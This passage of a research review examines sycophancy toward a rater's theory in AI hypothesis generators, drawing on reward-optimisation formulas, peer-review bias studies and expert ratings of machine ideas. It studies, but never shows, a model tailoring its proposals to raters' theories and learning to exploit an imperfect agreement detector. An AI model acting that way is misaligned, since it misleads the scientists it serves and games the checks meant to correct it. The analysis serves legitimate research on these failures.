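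Variation can even reverse the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that rare, very high rewards can dominate under strong optimisation. Suppose every congruent idea scores 1, while 99 in 100 incongruent ideas score 0 and the other is so impressive that even this school's raters give it a 3. Starting from an even split, the congruent share rises to 70% at β = 1, then falls to 60% at β = 2 and 20% at β = 3, where the generator mostly repeats the few outstanding incongruent ideas. A measured average preference for congruent ideas is therefore a good guide to the effect of weak optimisation but may be misleading for strong optimisation. It would help to know whether raters recognise excellent ideas from rival schools.

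The size of the shift also depends on the base generator. With a gap of 0.5 at β = 4, a theory that appears in 5% of proposals rises to 28%, while one that already appears in 95% rises to just over 99%. In a field with one dominant theory, training on ratings might add little to the lean toward it that the generator had already learned from the literature.

### Removing the tilt with a penalty

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a mistaken user. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

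λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over the others. Of all the models that agree no more often than the base model did, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

In the one-school example, m₁ / m₀ for congruence is e^(0.5β), so the penalty λ is 0.5 at any β. Subtracting it cancels the gap and returns the congruent share to 50%. For the 70/30 panel, the penalty is about 0.20.

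The penalty depends on a reliable detector. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note that even agreement with a user is often implicit, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to exploit the detector's errors. A detector of congruence would have to recognise which theory a hypothesis supports even when the hypothesis never names it. A generator could learn to propose the same ideas in less recognisable terms. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty but do not test it, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

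A more serious problem is that developers of a hypothesis generator rarely know when a school is wrong. The original penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so it removes nothing of value, but a penalty on all ideas that agree with the school's views would also remove any lean that the school's knowledge justified.

### When an expert's commitments are evidence

The main objection to treating the tilt as a fault is that a generator that learns to share scientists' preferences may be learning what they know. Scientists usually have reasons for their commitments. They have read the literature, run experiments and watched ideas fail.

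In the worked example, whether training helps depends on which hypotheses are more often true. Suppose congruent hypotheses are true 30% of the time and others 10%. An even mix has a hit rate of 20%, and training that moves the mix to 88% congruent raises it to 27.6%. The penalty would undo that gain. If the rates are reversed, the same training lowers the hit rate to 12.4%. The formal argument is the same in both cases because the tilt depends on the rewards, not on whether the hypotheses are true.

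Even in the favourable case, training reduces the number of proposals that are both incongruent and true, from about five per 100 in the even mix to about one. True, incongruent ideas may be the ones the school most needs, since its members are unlikely to think of them unaided.

The hypotheses in a list may also tend to be true or false together. Suppose the school's theory has a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, each congruent hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and every incongruent one is false. If it is wrong, every congruent hypothesis is false and each incongruent one has a 25% chance of being true. These assumptions reproduce the overall rates of 30% and 10%. A list of nine congruent hypotheses and one incongruent one contains 2.8 true hypotheses on average, compared with 2.0 for a list of five and five. But the first list has a 70% chance of containing at least one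 true hypothesis, compared with 89% for the balanced list. A laboratory that can test only one idea should therefore choose a congruent one, but the balanced list is better for a field that needs any workable explanation. How far the evidence justifies favoring congruent hypotheses depends partly on what the proposals are for.

Another complication is that the generator may already have the experts' evidence. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) face this problem in *Pander Score*, which measures how far chat models defer to users. A patient who changes their mind after a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, because the diagnosis is new evidence. They therefore chose questions on which users were very unlikely to know anything the model did not.

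Experts who rate hypotheses may know about unpublished failures or have practical laboratory experience that is probably missing from a model's training data, but the published results they know are probably already in it. Suppose the literature favours a theory by three to one, and the base generator already gives it 75% of its proposals. Raters who favour the theory because they read the same papers then add a rating gap of 0.5 in its favour. At β = 4, the theory's share rises to 96% without any new evidence, because training has in effect counted the literature twice.

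### Updating on what a user says

Researchers have tested the same objection for opinion sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes that models agree with mistaken users largely because they give too much weight to information in the prompt, whoever supplies it. Using that information is normally helpful, and on this view sycophancy results from doing it too much.

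They gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions, each with a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when the user merely believed it. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's. However, the models were more likely to follow an unsupported claim from the user than one from a neutral third party.

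If models wanted the user's approval, we would expect them to answer differently when the user would see the answer. The researchers told the models in some trials that the user would see it, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The researchers checked separately that the models understood the difference and could act on it.

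Models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist good advice. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5's figures were 78% and 98%. Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. In two smaller open models, zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

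Penalising congruence therefore carries a risk, because a generator that learned to resist its raters' theories might also stop learning from their expertise. But the experiments concern claims that a model reads in its prompt. They are relevant to a generator that tailors its ideas to a user's publication list, since it may be treating the list as evidence about the science. They cannot explain a lean that appears after a neutral request, because the prompt then contains no claim to update on. Sycophancy may also have several mechanisms. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work, so a result about factual answers may not extend to choosing hypotheses.

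### Borrowed expertise and sycophancy

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that whether a model should change its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer is true. The same standard makes sense for hypotheses. A generator that adopts its raters' theory for bad reasons is still sycophantic if the theory later turns out to be right. The higher hit rate of 27.6% therefore shows that a lean was useful, but not that it was warranted.

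Bayes' rule clarifies what a warranted lean would require. Suppose experts give high marks to 60% of true hypotheses and 40% of false ones. A high mark should then raise the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to 27%. If they give high marks to 60% of both, the probability should stay at 20%. Experts who approve of every idea congruent with their views might still be right that such ideas are true more often, but their marks would not help anyone choose among those ideas.

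Ratings probably reflect both knowledge and bias. Danielle Li's study of grant reviewers, which the next section covers, found that reviewers close to an applicant's work were both more biased and better informed. The aim would then be to remove only the part of the reward gap that the evidence doesn't justify, though nobody knows how to measure the justified part directly. If the evidence justified a gap of 0.3 and the raters produced one of 0.5, the right penalty would be 0.2. At β = 4, this would leave 77% of proposals congruent, compared with 88% without a penalty and 50% with a penalty of 0.5, which would remove the whole gap.

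*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy without needing to know the right answer. The researchers ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The third party's opinion shows how much weight the model gives to the opinion as information, and any further shift when the user holds it counts as sycophancy. They also measure how far the model's final probability is from the one Bayes' rule would derive from its own earlier estimates. Sycophancy can reduce this error when the model would otherwise have responded too weakly to evidence, which the paper describes as being right for the wrong reason.

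A similar standard for hypotheses would compare a generator that learned a school's theory and arguments from text with one that was also trained on the school's ratings. If the second generator leans further towards the theory, the extra lean needs a justification. It is borrowed expertise if the ratings contain knowledge missing from the text, such as which congruent ideas have already failed in the laboratory. Such ratings should help the generator distinguish good congruent ideas from bad ones, and should sometimes count against the school's theory. If the ratings make congruent ideas more common without adding such knowledge, the extra lean is idea-level sycophancy. Stronger optimisation can also turn borrowed expertise into sycophancy, because raising β from 1 to 4 increases the lean without adding to the experts' knowledge.

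## How human reviewers treat proposals close to their own work

The formal argument holds only if raters prefer congruent hypotheses to other ideas of equal merit. Peer review is a good place to look for this preference, since scientists have long judged each other's papers and grant proposals. Reviewers in several studies favoured work close to their own, but those in one large experiment gave it lower scores.

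Some of the conflict comes from different meanings of "close". Two scientists are close in topic if they study the same thing, close in network if they have published together or share collaborators, and close in theory if they accept the same explanations and methods. An IIT adherent and a GNWT adherent who both study anaesthesia are close in topic but not in theory, and a joint experiment could make them close in network too. Only closeness in theory bears directly on idea-level sycophancy. It is also the hardest to measure, so the largest studies used keywords, co-authorship or citations instead.

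### Results for and against a reviewer's theory

In the most direct test, *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether children who receive prizes for solving puzzles lose interest when the prizes stop. Critics of behaviourism thought they might, and behaviourists mostly denied it.

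All the referees saw the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney randomly varied the rest. In one version the results supported the behaviourists. In another he swapped the labels on two groups' data, so the same figures counted against the behaviourists. A third version contained no results. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Results supported behaviourism | Results opposed it | No results |
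|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The referees found the topic about equally relevant in every version, but they rated identical methods 1.8 points higher when the results supported behaviourism. They also seem to have read those manuscripts less critically. Mahoney had accidentally left a mistake in the manuscripts, describing eight children in groups of three. 25% of the referees who saw favourable results pointed it out, compared with 71% of those who saw unfavourable ones.

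Each version went to only about 15 referees, and Mahoney inferred their views from their connection with the journal. The referees also agreed poorly on whether to publish, scoring 0.30 where 1 would be perfect, although they had predicted 0.72. A reward model trained on thousands of such ratings would average out much of this disagreement but keep any preference that most raters shared.

The version without results is the most like a hypothesis, because the referees judged the study before seeing an answer. They recommended it about as warmly as the version with favourable results. These behaviourists were apparently willing to approve a study that could have contradicted their views, perhaps because they expected it to support them. This is some evidence against the worry that raters would teach a generator to avoid risky tests. However, the study was presented as an open question, whereas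 a hypothesis is usually a prediction. Raters might react to an unwelcome prediction much as Mahoney's referees reacted to unwelcome results.

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found a similar effect among advanced science students and practising scientists. Both groups judged research reports to be of higher quality when the findings agreed with their beliefs, and among the students the effect was larger for stronger beliefs. The practising scientists were parapsychologists and sceptics. Ersby (2013) writes in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* that Koehler sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics versions of a report on an invented telepathy experiment that differed in quality and results, and about a third replied. The sceptics favoured results that matched their beliefs somewhat more than the parapsychologists did, though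 the difference was only marginally significant.

Scientific training may not remove the effect of prior beliefs. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced ratings of invented findings, particularly among psychological scientists.

All three studies compared the findings with the reviewer's beliefs, so they come closer to measuring the effect of a reviewer's theory than the effect of topic or network. But they asked people to judge evidence, and some distrust of a surprising result is reasonable if a reviewer's commitments count as evidence. Marking down an untested hypothesis is slightly different, because there is no result yet to distrust.

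### Camps and co-authors

Travis and Collins reported in 1991 on committees that evaluated physics grants. The members thought it crucial to know which camp a referee came from. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues recount one case in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018). All the reports on a proposal came from a single camp, and a committee member tried to correct this by asking for more, because the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society". Travis and Collins called favouritism that comes from shared ideas "cognitive cronyism". Their observations are about closeness of theory, but they don't show how much it changed the scores.

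Other panellists have described correcting their own judgements in a similar way. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) draws on 81 interviews about fellowship competitions in the social sciences and humanities. Panellists preferred different kinds of theory and method, but they said a fair reviewer judges a proposal by the standards of its own field. Almost all of them believed their panels had been fair.

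Developers could give the same instruction to people who rate hypotheses, though the interviews are weak evidence that it would work. People may not notice their own bias, and these panellists had to defend their opinions to colleagues from other disciplines. Someone rating ideas alone would not have to do this. In a separate study by Lamont, which Teplitskiy and colleagues quote, one evaluator admitted that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you".

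Teplitskiy and colleagues measured favouritism in reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge whether the science is valid and to ignore its importance. The researchers counted the steps between each reviewer and the nearest author in a co-authorship network, then compared reviewers of the same manuscript. Each step closer raised the score by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Reviewers who had published with an author had an estimated 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers.

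Nepotism could explain this pattern, as could scientists agreeing with their own school of thought. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because reviewers at *PLOS ONE* have little to gain from nepotism. The journal accepts about 70% of submissions and has almost unlimited space, so papers barely compete. Hiding authors' names from reviewers should reduce nepotism, but experiments that did so have had inconsistent effects.

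Their main argument concerns reviewers who had never published with any of a manuscript's authors. If nepotism caused the advantage, it should mostly disappear beyond direct co-authors, whereas an advantage from shared views would probably fade more gradually. Co-authors scored manuscripts 0.14 points higher than co-authors of co-authors did, and this second group scored them 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers. The two differences were statistically indistinguishable, which fits a gradual decline.

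Teplitskiy and colleagues call these arguments suggestive, and that seems right. They did not classify the theories in the manuscripts, and a reviewer two steps away might know the authors socially or understand their methods better. The study also did not measure the manuscripts' quality, so the close reviewers may have been too kind or the distant ones too harsh. Closeness and the other reviewer characteristics in the model explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript.

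Even a small preference could matter after training. The scores of co-authors and the most distant reviewers differed by 0.23 points. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread seen in first-round reviews, this roughly equals preferring the closer work in 57% of comparisons, or a reward gap of 0.3. In the previous section's model, that gap would raise the congruent share of proposals from 50% to about 77% at β = 4. This calculation assumes that the whole difference came from shared theory and that all the raters belonged to one school, so it is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

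### Harsher scores for familiar topics

The main evidence in the other direction comes from a field experiment at a US medical school, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run a grant competition for research on endocrine disease. The first round asked for hypotheses and approaches in proposals averaging about six pages, so the task was more like rating a generator's ideas than reviewing a finished paper. The organisers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

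A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. The evaluators furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones did, or about 0.9 points higher after adjusting for some evaluators being more generous in general. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that closeness of topic caused the lower scores. Hiding the names should have removed most of the influence of personal connections.

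Boudreau and colleagues think experts gave lower scores because they noticed more problems. Professional rivalry seems a less likely cause. Rivals should have been especially hard on proposals that were both very close to their own work and very novel, but there was no sign of this in the data. The drop in scores grew steadily with closeness and did not depend significantly on the evaluator's seniority.

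But keywords are a poor guide to theory. Two proposals about anaesthesia and consciousness could have nearly identical keywords even if one assumed integrated information theory and the other global neuronal workspace theory. Suppose evaluators who know a topic well take off one point for the flaws they notice, then add half a point if they share the proposal's theory or subtract half a point if they oppose it. If they are evenly divided, their average score will be one point lower, and a study that compares keywords will detect their strictness but miss the effect of shared theory.

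This strictness might also have little effect on training. When a rater who knows anaesthesia well compares two explanations of it, strictness lowers both scores and leaves the choice unchanged. A preference for one theory could still change the choice. Strictness would matter more if developers pooled scores for ideas on different topics, since a generator might then learn to propose ideas in areas its raters know less well. Bao and colleagues' survey, which the next section covers, found a preference for similar ideas instead.

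Boudreau and colleagues also estimated the effect of novelty, which they measured by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. With other characteristics held constant, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase raised scores.

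The novelty result is less certain than the topic result because the organisers could not assign novelty at random. It also comes from only 689 of the 2,130 scores and depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without those adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that evaluators misunderstand ideas from outside the established paradigm, but they cannot rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

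If the penalty is real, it could contribute to the pool-wide form of sycophancy. Evaluators near and far from the topic seemed to apply it about equally, so adding raters from neighbouring fields might not remove it. But a proposal can combine keywords in a new way and still fit an old theory. An IIT adherent who proposed an unusual experiment on octopuses, for example, could score high on this measure of novelty without questioning IIT.

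### Bias and knowledge in the same reviewers

Reviewers might favour work related to their own and also judge its quality more accurately. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) separates these effects using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

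In Li's model, a reviewer recommends an unrelated application if its expected quality is above a threshold U. For a related application, the threshold is U − B, where B is the reviewer's bias. The reviewer also has more accurate information about the related application. Bias therefore helps every related applicant, while expertise helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones. Li can use this difference to estimate the two effects separately, provided there is an independent measure of quality.

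For that measure, Li matched applications to papers the applicants published soon afterwards and counted those papers' citations. This worked even for many rejected applications, because applicants had often nearly finished the research before asking for money. Li then compared applicants who were considered at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were "permanent" committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones.

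Each additional permanent committee member whose work was related to the applicant's raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite 2.2% from the later published version. Committees were also better at judging related work. When at least one permanent member's work was related to the applicant's, the link between the application's quality and its score was over 50% stronger.

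Li estimated that ignoring these relationships would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%, because the loss of expertise would have outweighed the reduction in bias. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Developers who excluded all raters from the relevant school might therefore get a reward model that was less biased but worse at recognising good ideas.

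Scientists may cite someone who shares their topic, network or theory, but they also cite people they disagree with. The bias Li measured may therefore include loyalty to colleagues or enthusiasm for a subject. Li quotes one NIH reviewer on applicants from outside the reviewer's speciality: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." A reviewer with that attitude might still be impartial between two rival theories of neurotoxicology.

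The measure of quality could also contain some of the bias that Li wanted to separate from it. A large school of thought publishes more papers, and its members may mostly cite work that fits their theory. A reviewer who favoured that school would then seem good at recognising quality, even if they had only predicted which papers its members would like.

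## How experts rate machine-generated ideas

Peer reviewers judge work that other people designed and usually finished. A developer training a hypothesis generator needs ratings of rougher ideas, often a few sentences from a language model. In the largest collection of such ratings, scientists preferred suggestions that resembled their own hypotheses, but it is less clear whether their theoretical commitments were the reason.

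### Suggestions for the rater's own paper

Bao and colleagues asked scientists to judge machine answers to questions the scientists had already studied. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract the background, the main puzzle and the authors' hypotheses from each. In one example, the puzzle is why people repay small loans more reliably when a group is liable for each member's debt. The authors' hypothesis is that group members monitor one another and put social pressure on defaulters.

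Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the background and the puzzle alone. The researchers discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence too similar to the human answer, to keep that answer from leaking. Each author received five suggestions, chosen to differ from one another, and rated their novelty, feasibility and probability of being true from 1 to 9, as well as how willing they would be to adopt each idea. Only about 6% of the 112,101 invited scientists took part, but they resembled the others in age, publications, citations and past use of AI.

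The researchers used an embedding model to measure how similar each suggestion was to the author's own hypotheses. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. When the researchers had a language model reword 1,000 hypotheses, 95% of the rewordings scored at least 0.82 out of a maximum of 1 for similarity to the original.

Comparing the raw ratings of different scientists would be misleading, because some people are generous to every idea. Bao and colleagues therefore split each measurement into the scientist's average and the idea's difference from that average. In simplified form, their regression is

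adoption = b₁(s − s̄) + b₂s̄ + similar terms for novelty, feasibility and probability + the scientist's field, seniority and past use of AI.

Here s is an idea's similarity to the scientist's own hypotheses, and s̄ is the average similarity of the ideas that scientist rated. The coefficient b₁ describes how one person chooses among several suggestions, while b₂ describes differences between people. The estimate of b₁ was 1.28, with a margin of error of about 0.24. If a scientist gives two suggestions the same ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, but their similarities are 0.6 and 0.7, the regression predicts that willingness to adopt will be 0.13 points higher for the more similar one.

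That figure leaves out part of the preference, because the three quality ratings also changed with similarity. A one-unit rise in similarity was associated with increases of 3.42 points in rated probability and 2.29 in feasibility, and a decrease of 3.15 in novelty. A whole unit is unrealistically large, so the table shows the effect of a 0.1 rise, with each change in a quality rating multiplied by that rating's weight in the adoption regression.

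| Route | Change in rating | Weight on adoption | Effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems more probable | +0.34 | 0.31 | +0.11 |
| Seems more feasible | +0.23 | 0.13 | +0.03 |
| Seems less novel | −0.32 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Similarity at equal quality ratings | | | +0.13 |
| Total | | | +0.23 |

The total is an estimate that assumes the separate regressions are comparable. It is about the same size as the 8% gap Bao and colleagues reported between medical scientists, who were the most willing to adopt machine ideas, and social scientists, who were the least willing. An idea would need a probability rating about 0.7 points higher to gain as much without becoming more similar.

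Scientists gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty, so the loss of novelty cancels little of the gain. Bao and colleagues also call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, but that ranking depends on the units, because one unit of probability is one step on a nine-point scale, whereas one unit of similarity is the difference between an unrelated text and an exact copy.

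### What the similarity score could reflect

Similar wording is a rough guide to shared theory, as three more answers to the loan puzzle could illustrate. The first, that monitoring works best when group members live close together, fits the author's theory. The second, that monitoring makes no difference to repayment, contradicts the theory but uses much of the same vocabulary. An embedding model might score both as similar to the author's hypothesis. It would probably give a lower score to the third, that groups keep risky borrowers out before anyone lends them money, even if the author found this compatible with monitoring.

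All five suggestions addressed the same puzzle, so the survey controlled for topic better than the peer-review studies that compared keywords. But suggestions about one puzzle can still involve different subjects. A biologist who studies a particular protein may prefer explanations that mention it, whichever theory they support.

If shared theory were the main cause, the preference might be strongest in fields with many competing schools. The similarity coefficient was 1.13 in the social sciences, and no other field differed significantly from that. This is only weak evidence against shared theory as the main cause, because the estimates for some fields were imprecise and the similarity score may miss theoretical differences in any field.

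Unlike the language models, the raters also usually knew how their own hypotheses had fared, because they had written empirical papers about these puzzles. If the data supported a rater's hypothesis, that rater had good reason to give a similar suggestion a high probability. Some of the 3.42 therefore probably reflects expertise.

The preference that remained at equal quality ratings also has innocent explanations. The feasibility rating covered whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test the idea, not whether the scientist rating it had the equipment, skills or time. Researchers can sensibly prefer projects that suit their laboratories, even when they think another idea is equally good. The three ratings may also miss some of what a scientist likes about an idea, and part of that could show up as a preference for similarity.

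However, commitments may also have influenced the quality ratings, because a hypothesis seems more probable to someone who accepts the theory behind it. So it would be a mistake to treat the 0.13 as bias and the other 0.10 as a fair assessment of quality.

### What a reward model could inherit

Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the novelty, feasibility and probability ratings. They left out willingness to adopt, so the model had no direct way to learn the preference that remained when quality ratings were equal. Leaving it out was probably also sensible because adoption seems to depend partly on attitudes unrelated to an idea's merits. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the suggestions but did not judge their quality significantly differently.

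The researchers turned each scientist's ratings into pairs and removed the ties. They then extended the Bradley–Terry method to take account of how strongly the scientist preferred one idea. For each pair, training minimises

−ln σ(Δ − λm),

where Δ is the preferred idea's lead in predicted reward, m is the gap between the two human ratings, λ controls how much that gap matters, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With λ above zero, the reward model has to give a bigger lead to an idea that beat its rival by four points than to one that won by a single point.

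The biology version chose the idea the scientist had rated higher in 69% of comparisons for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility, all on ideas it had not trained on. Three leading general-purpose reward models did little better than chance. The researchers also found that pairs of conference reviewers agreed about which of two submissions was better 61% of the time, though this is a loose comparison because the reviewers were judging whole papers.

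The reward model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, which a conference reviewer would not have. The model could therefore learn that ideas close to those hypotheses tend to get high marks for probability and low marks for novelty. A developer who supplied each user's hypotheses when selecting ideas might then produce rater-specific sycophancy. Supplying one school's hypotheses for every request could produce something closer to the pool-wide form. A useful check would be how well the similarity score alone predicts the scientists' choices.

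The effect on a generator would depend on how the developer combined the three scores. If the reward model reproduced the survey's averages, selecting for high probability scores would favour ideas similar to the rater's own, and selecting for high novelty scores would penalise them. Adding the three scores with equal weight would favour similar ideas by about 0.26 rating points for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

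The choice of raters affected what the reward model learned. With training settings held fixed, a model trained only on biologists' ratings predicted biologists' choices better than one trained on ratings from every field. Its accuracy was 5.5 points higher for novelty, 5.4 for feasibility and 2.9 for probability. Bao and colleagues attribute this to differences in taste between fields. Biologists may also know which biological ideas are testable, so the result does not show that the model learned the commitments of a school of thought.

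They found a smaller sign that individual views matter when they asked ordinary language models to imitate the ratings. Adding the scientist's own hypotheses to the prompt brought most models' scores slightly closer to the scientist's. This addition made no significant difference to the best model, a version of o4-mini that searched the web, and no model's scores correlated with the human scores above 0.35.

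Some distortions were present before this training. All 26 generators were less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect on a disease. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from a literature in which null results rarely appear. Null hypotheses can be awkward for a theory that predicts an effect, so a generator that avoids them might seem to favor the theory even though no rater had rewarded that avoidance.

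### Interest and distance from the rater's field

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) reports another large survey, in which 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated how interesting they found 4,451 personalised ideas. Almost all the raters were natural scientists. GPT-4 wrote each idea as a joint project between the rater and an anonymous colleague, who might work at the same institute or in a completely different discipline.

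The average rating was 2.40 out of 5. The raters gave 37% of the ideas the lowest possible score and 25% a 4 or 5. In a small follow-up with six group leaders in physics-related fields, ideas from PhD students did no better than GPT-4's, though the students had only ten minutes for each idea and no access to reference material.

Raters' interest fell by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of extra distance between the two researchers' fields, though the correlation for individual ideas was modest, at −0.22. Gu and Krenn point out that a project with a distant colleague also lies further from the rater's own expertise, so the raters may have disliked interdisciplinary work in general or just preferred ideas closer to their own field. Like keywords, the distance measure captures topic better than theory.

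This appears to conflict with the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own topics. The difference may be that those evaluators judged other people's proposals, while the group leaders considered projects they might join and the researchers in Bao and colleagues' survey considered extensions of their own work. Specialists can be strict about other people's proposals in their field and still prefer to work in it. If so, a generator may learn to stay closer to raters' own topics when they are asked which ideas they would like to pursue than when they are asked which ideas deserve funding.

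The group leaders tended to give lower ratings to ideas that started from a concept that appears alongside many others in the literature, or one whose papers attract many citations. Gu and Krenn also used a separate model to find pairs of concepts likely to become highly cited together. Ideas built on these pairs had an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for random pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. A generator trained to win citations might therefore develop different preferences from one trained to interest experts. The results also suggest that experts can prefer nearby fields without preferring fashionable subjects.

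Gu and Krenn then tried to predict which ideas would score 4 or 5. They gave a small neural network 25 facts about each idea's concepts, such as how often they appear together and how highly cited they are, but not the idea itself. Given one high-scoring idea and one lower-scoring idea, the network would rank the high-scoring one first 63% of the time. GPT-4o, which could read the ideas and information about the rater's research, reached 67%.

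The neural network never received the reasoning behind an idea, so it could not have judged whether that reasoning was sound. A reward model can likewise predict experts' ratings fairly well from an idea's subject and its position in the literature, so its accuracy alone would not show whether it had learned to recognise good hypotheses or just the sort its raters like.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

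None of these ratings depended on testing the ideas, and two studies of research on language technology show how much that can matter. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 79 reviewers score ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the machine ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though the models are now several generations old.

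For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), the same three researchers recruited 43 people to carry out machine and human ideas, and other reviewers scored the finished projects. Scores fell more for the machine ideas than for the human ones, which removed the machine ideas' earlier advantage. By the later reviewers' standards, the original ratings had been too favourable to the machine ideas. A generator trained on those original ratings could learn to write proposals that look better than they turn out to be.

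The two studies compared machine ideas with human ideas, but a test of idea-level sycophancy would need to compare congruent ideas with incongruent ones. The machine ideas may have had practical problems that only became obvious when someone tried to carry them out, and their descriptions may have been polished enough to hide weak reasoning. Either would make the scores drop, even if nobody's theoretical commitments played a part.

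The novelty result makes congruence a less likely explanation. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated ideas as less novel when they resembled their own. If the reviewers here did the same, resemblance to their own ideas would have lowered the machine ideas' novelty scores, so something else probably raised them.

Comparing scores from before and after an experiment could also miss a bias that affects both rounds of reviewing. Suppose reviewers add half a point to any idea that fits their theory. Such an idea that deserves 5.5 before the experiment and 4.5 afterwards would score 6 and then 5. The drop is one point, the same as without the bias. Carrying out an idea produces new evidence, but if reviewers with the same commitments judge that evidence, their scores are not an independent measure of success.

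### Agreement among experts and model judges

Training on ratings also raises the question of how much experts agree. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers. For each vote, a researcher compared two proposals that different AI systems had written from the same list of references, and did not know which systems had written them. To judge overall quality, the researchers chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

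When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed about overall quality 57% of the time. Agreement was similar in small trials with biologists and physicists. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the computer scientists. Alpha corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, so 0.61 seems surprisingly high next to the raw agreement of 57%.

The experts may have disagreed because some pairs were nearly equal in quality, because some experts voted carelessly, or because some had lasting differences of opinion about which methods work. Only lasting differences could teach a generator to tailor ideas to particular raters. Researchers could look for them by checking whether the same experts kept disagreeing in the same direction.

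The experts did share some preferences, as the ranking of the systems hardly changed when Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random half of the experts. Some of these preferences seem to concern presentation. The longer proposal won 56% of comparisons between systems with similar ratings, and the top systems tended to supply formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans. Such detail can make an idea easier to assess, but it can also make a weak idea look more convincing.

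The study offers little evidence on whether experts prefer proposals close to their own work. The reference lists came from real papers in fields the experts knew, and a system's rank had almost no relation to how closely its proposals resembled those papers. But the papers did not necessarily represent the voters' views, and comparing system averages would hide opposite preferences among individual experts.

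Chen and colleagues then tested 14 language models as judges. The models matched the experts' votes on overall quality 60% to 73% of the time. They did worse on feasibility, where the best model reached 65%. The researchers conclude that models cannot yet reliably reproduce expert preferences.

Disagreement among the experts limits how well any judge could do, however. Suppose each expert sides with the panel's majority view with probability q on every pair. Two experts then agree with probability

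q² + (1 − q)².

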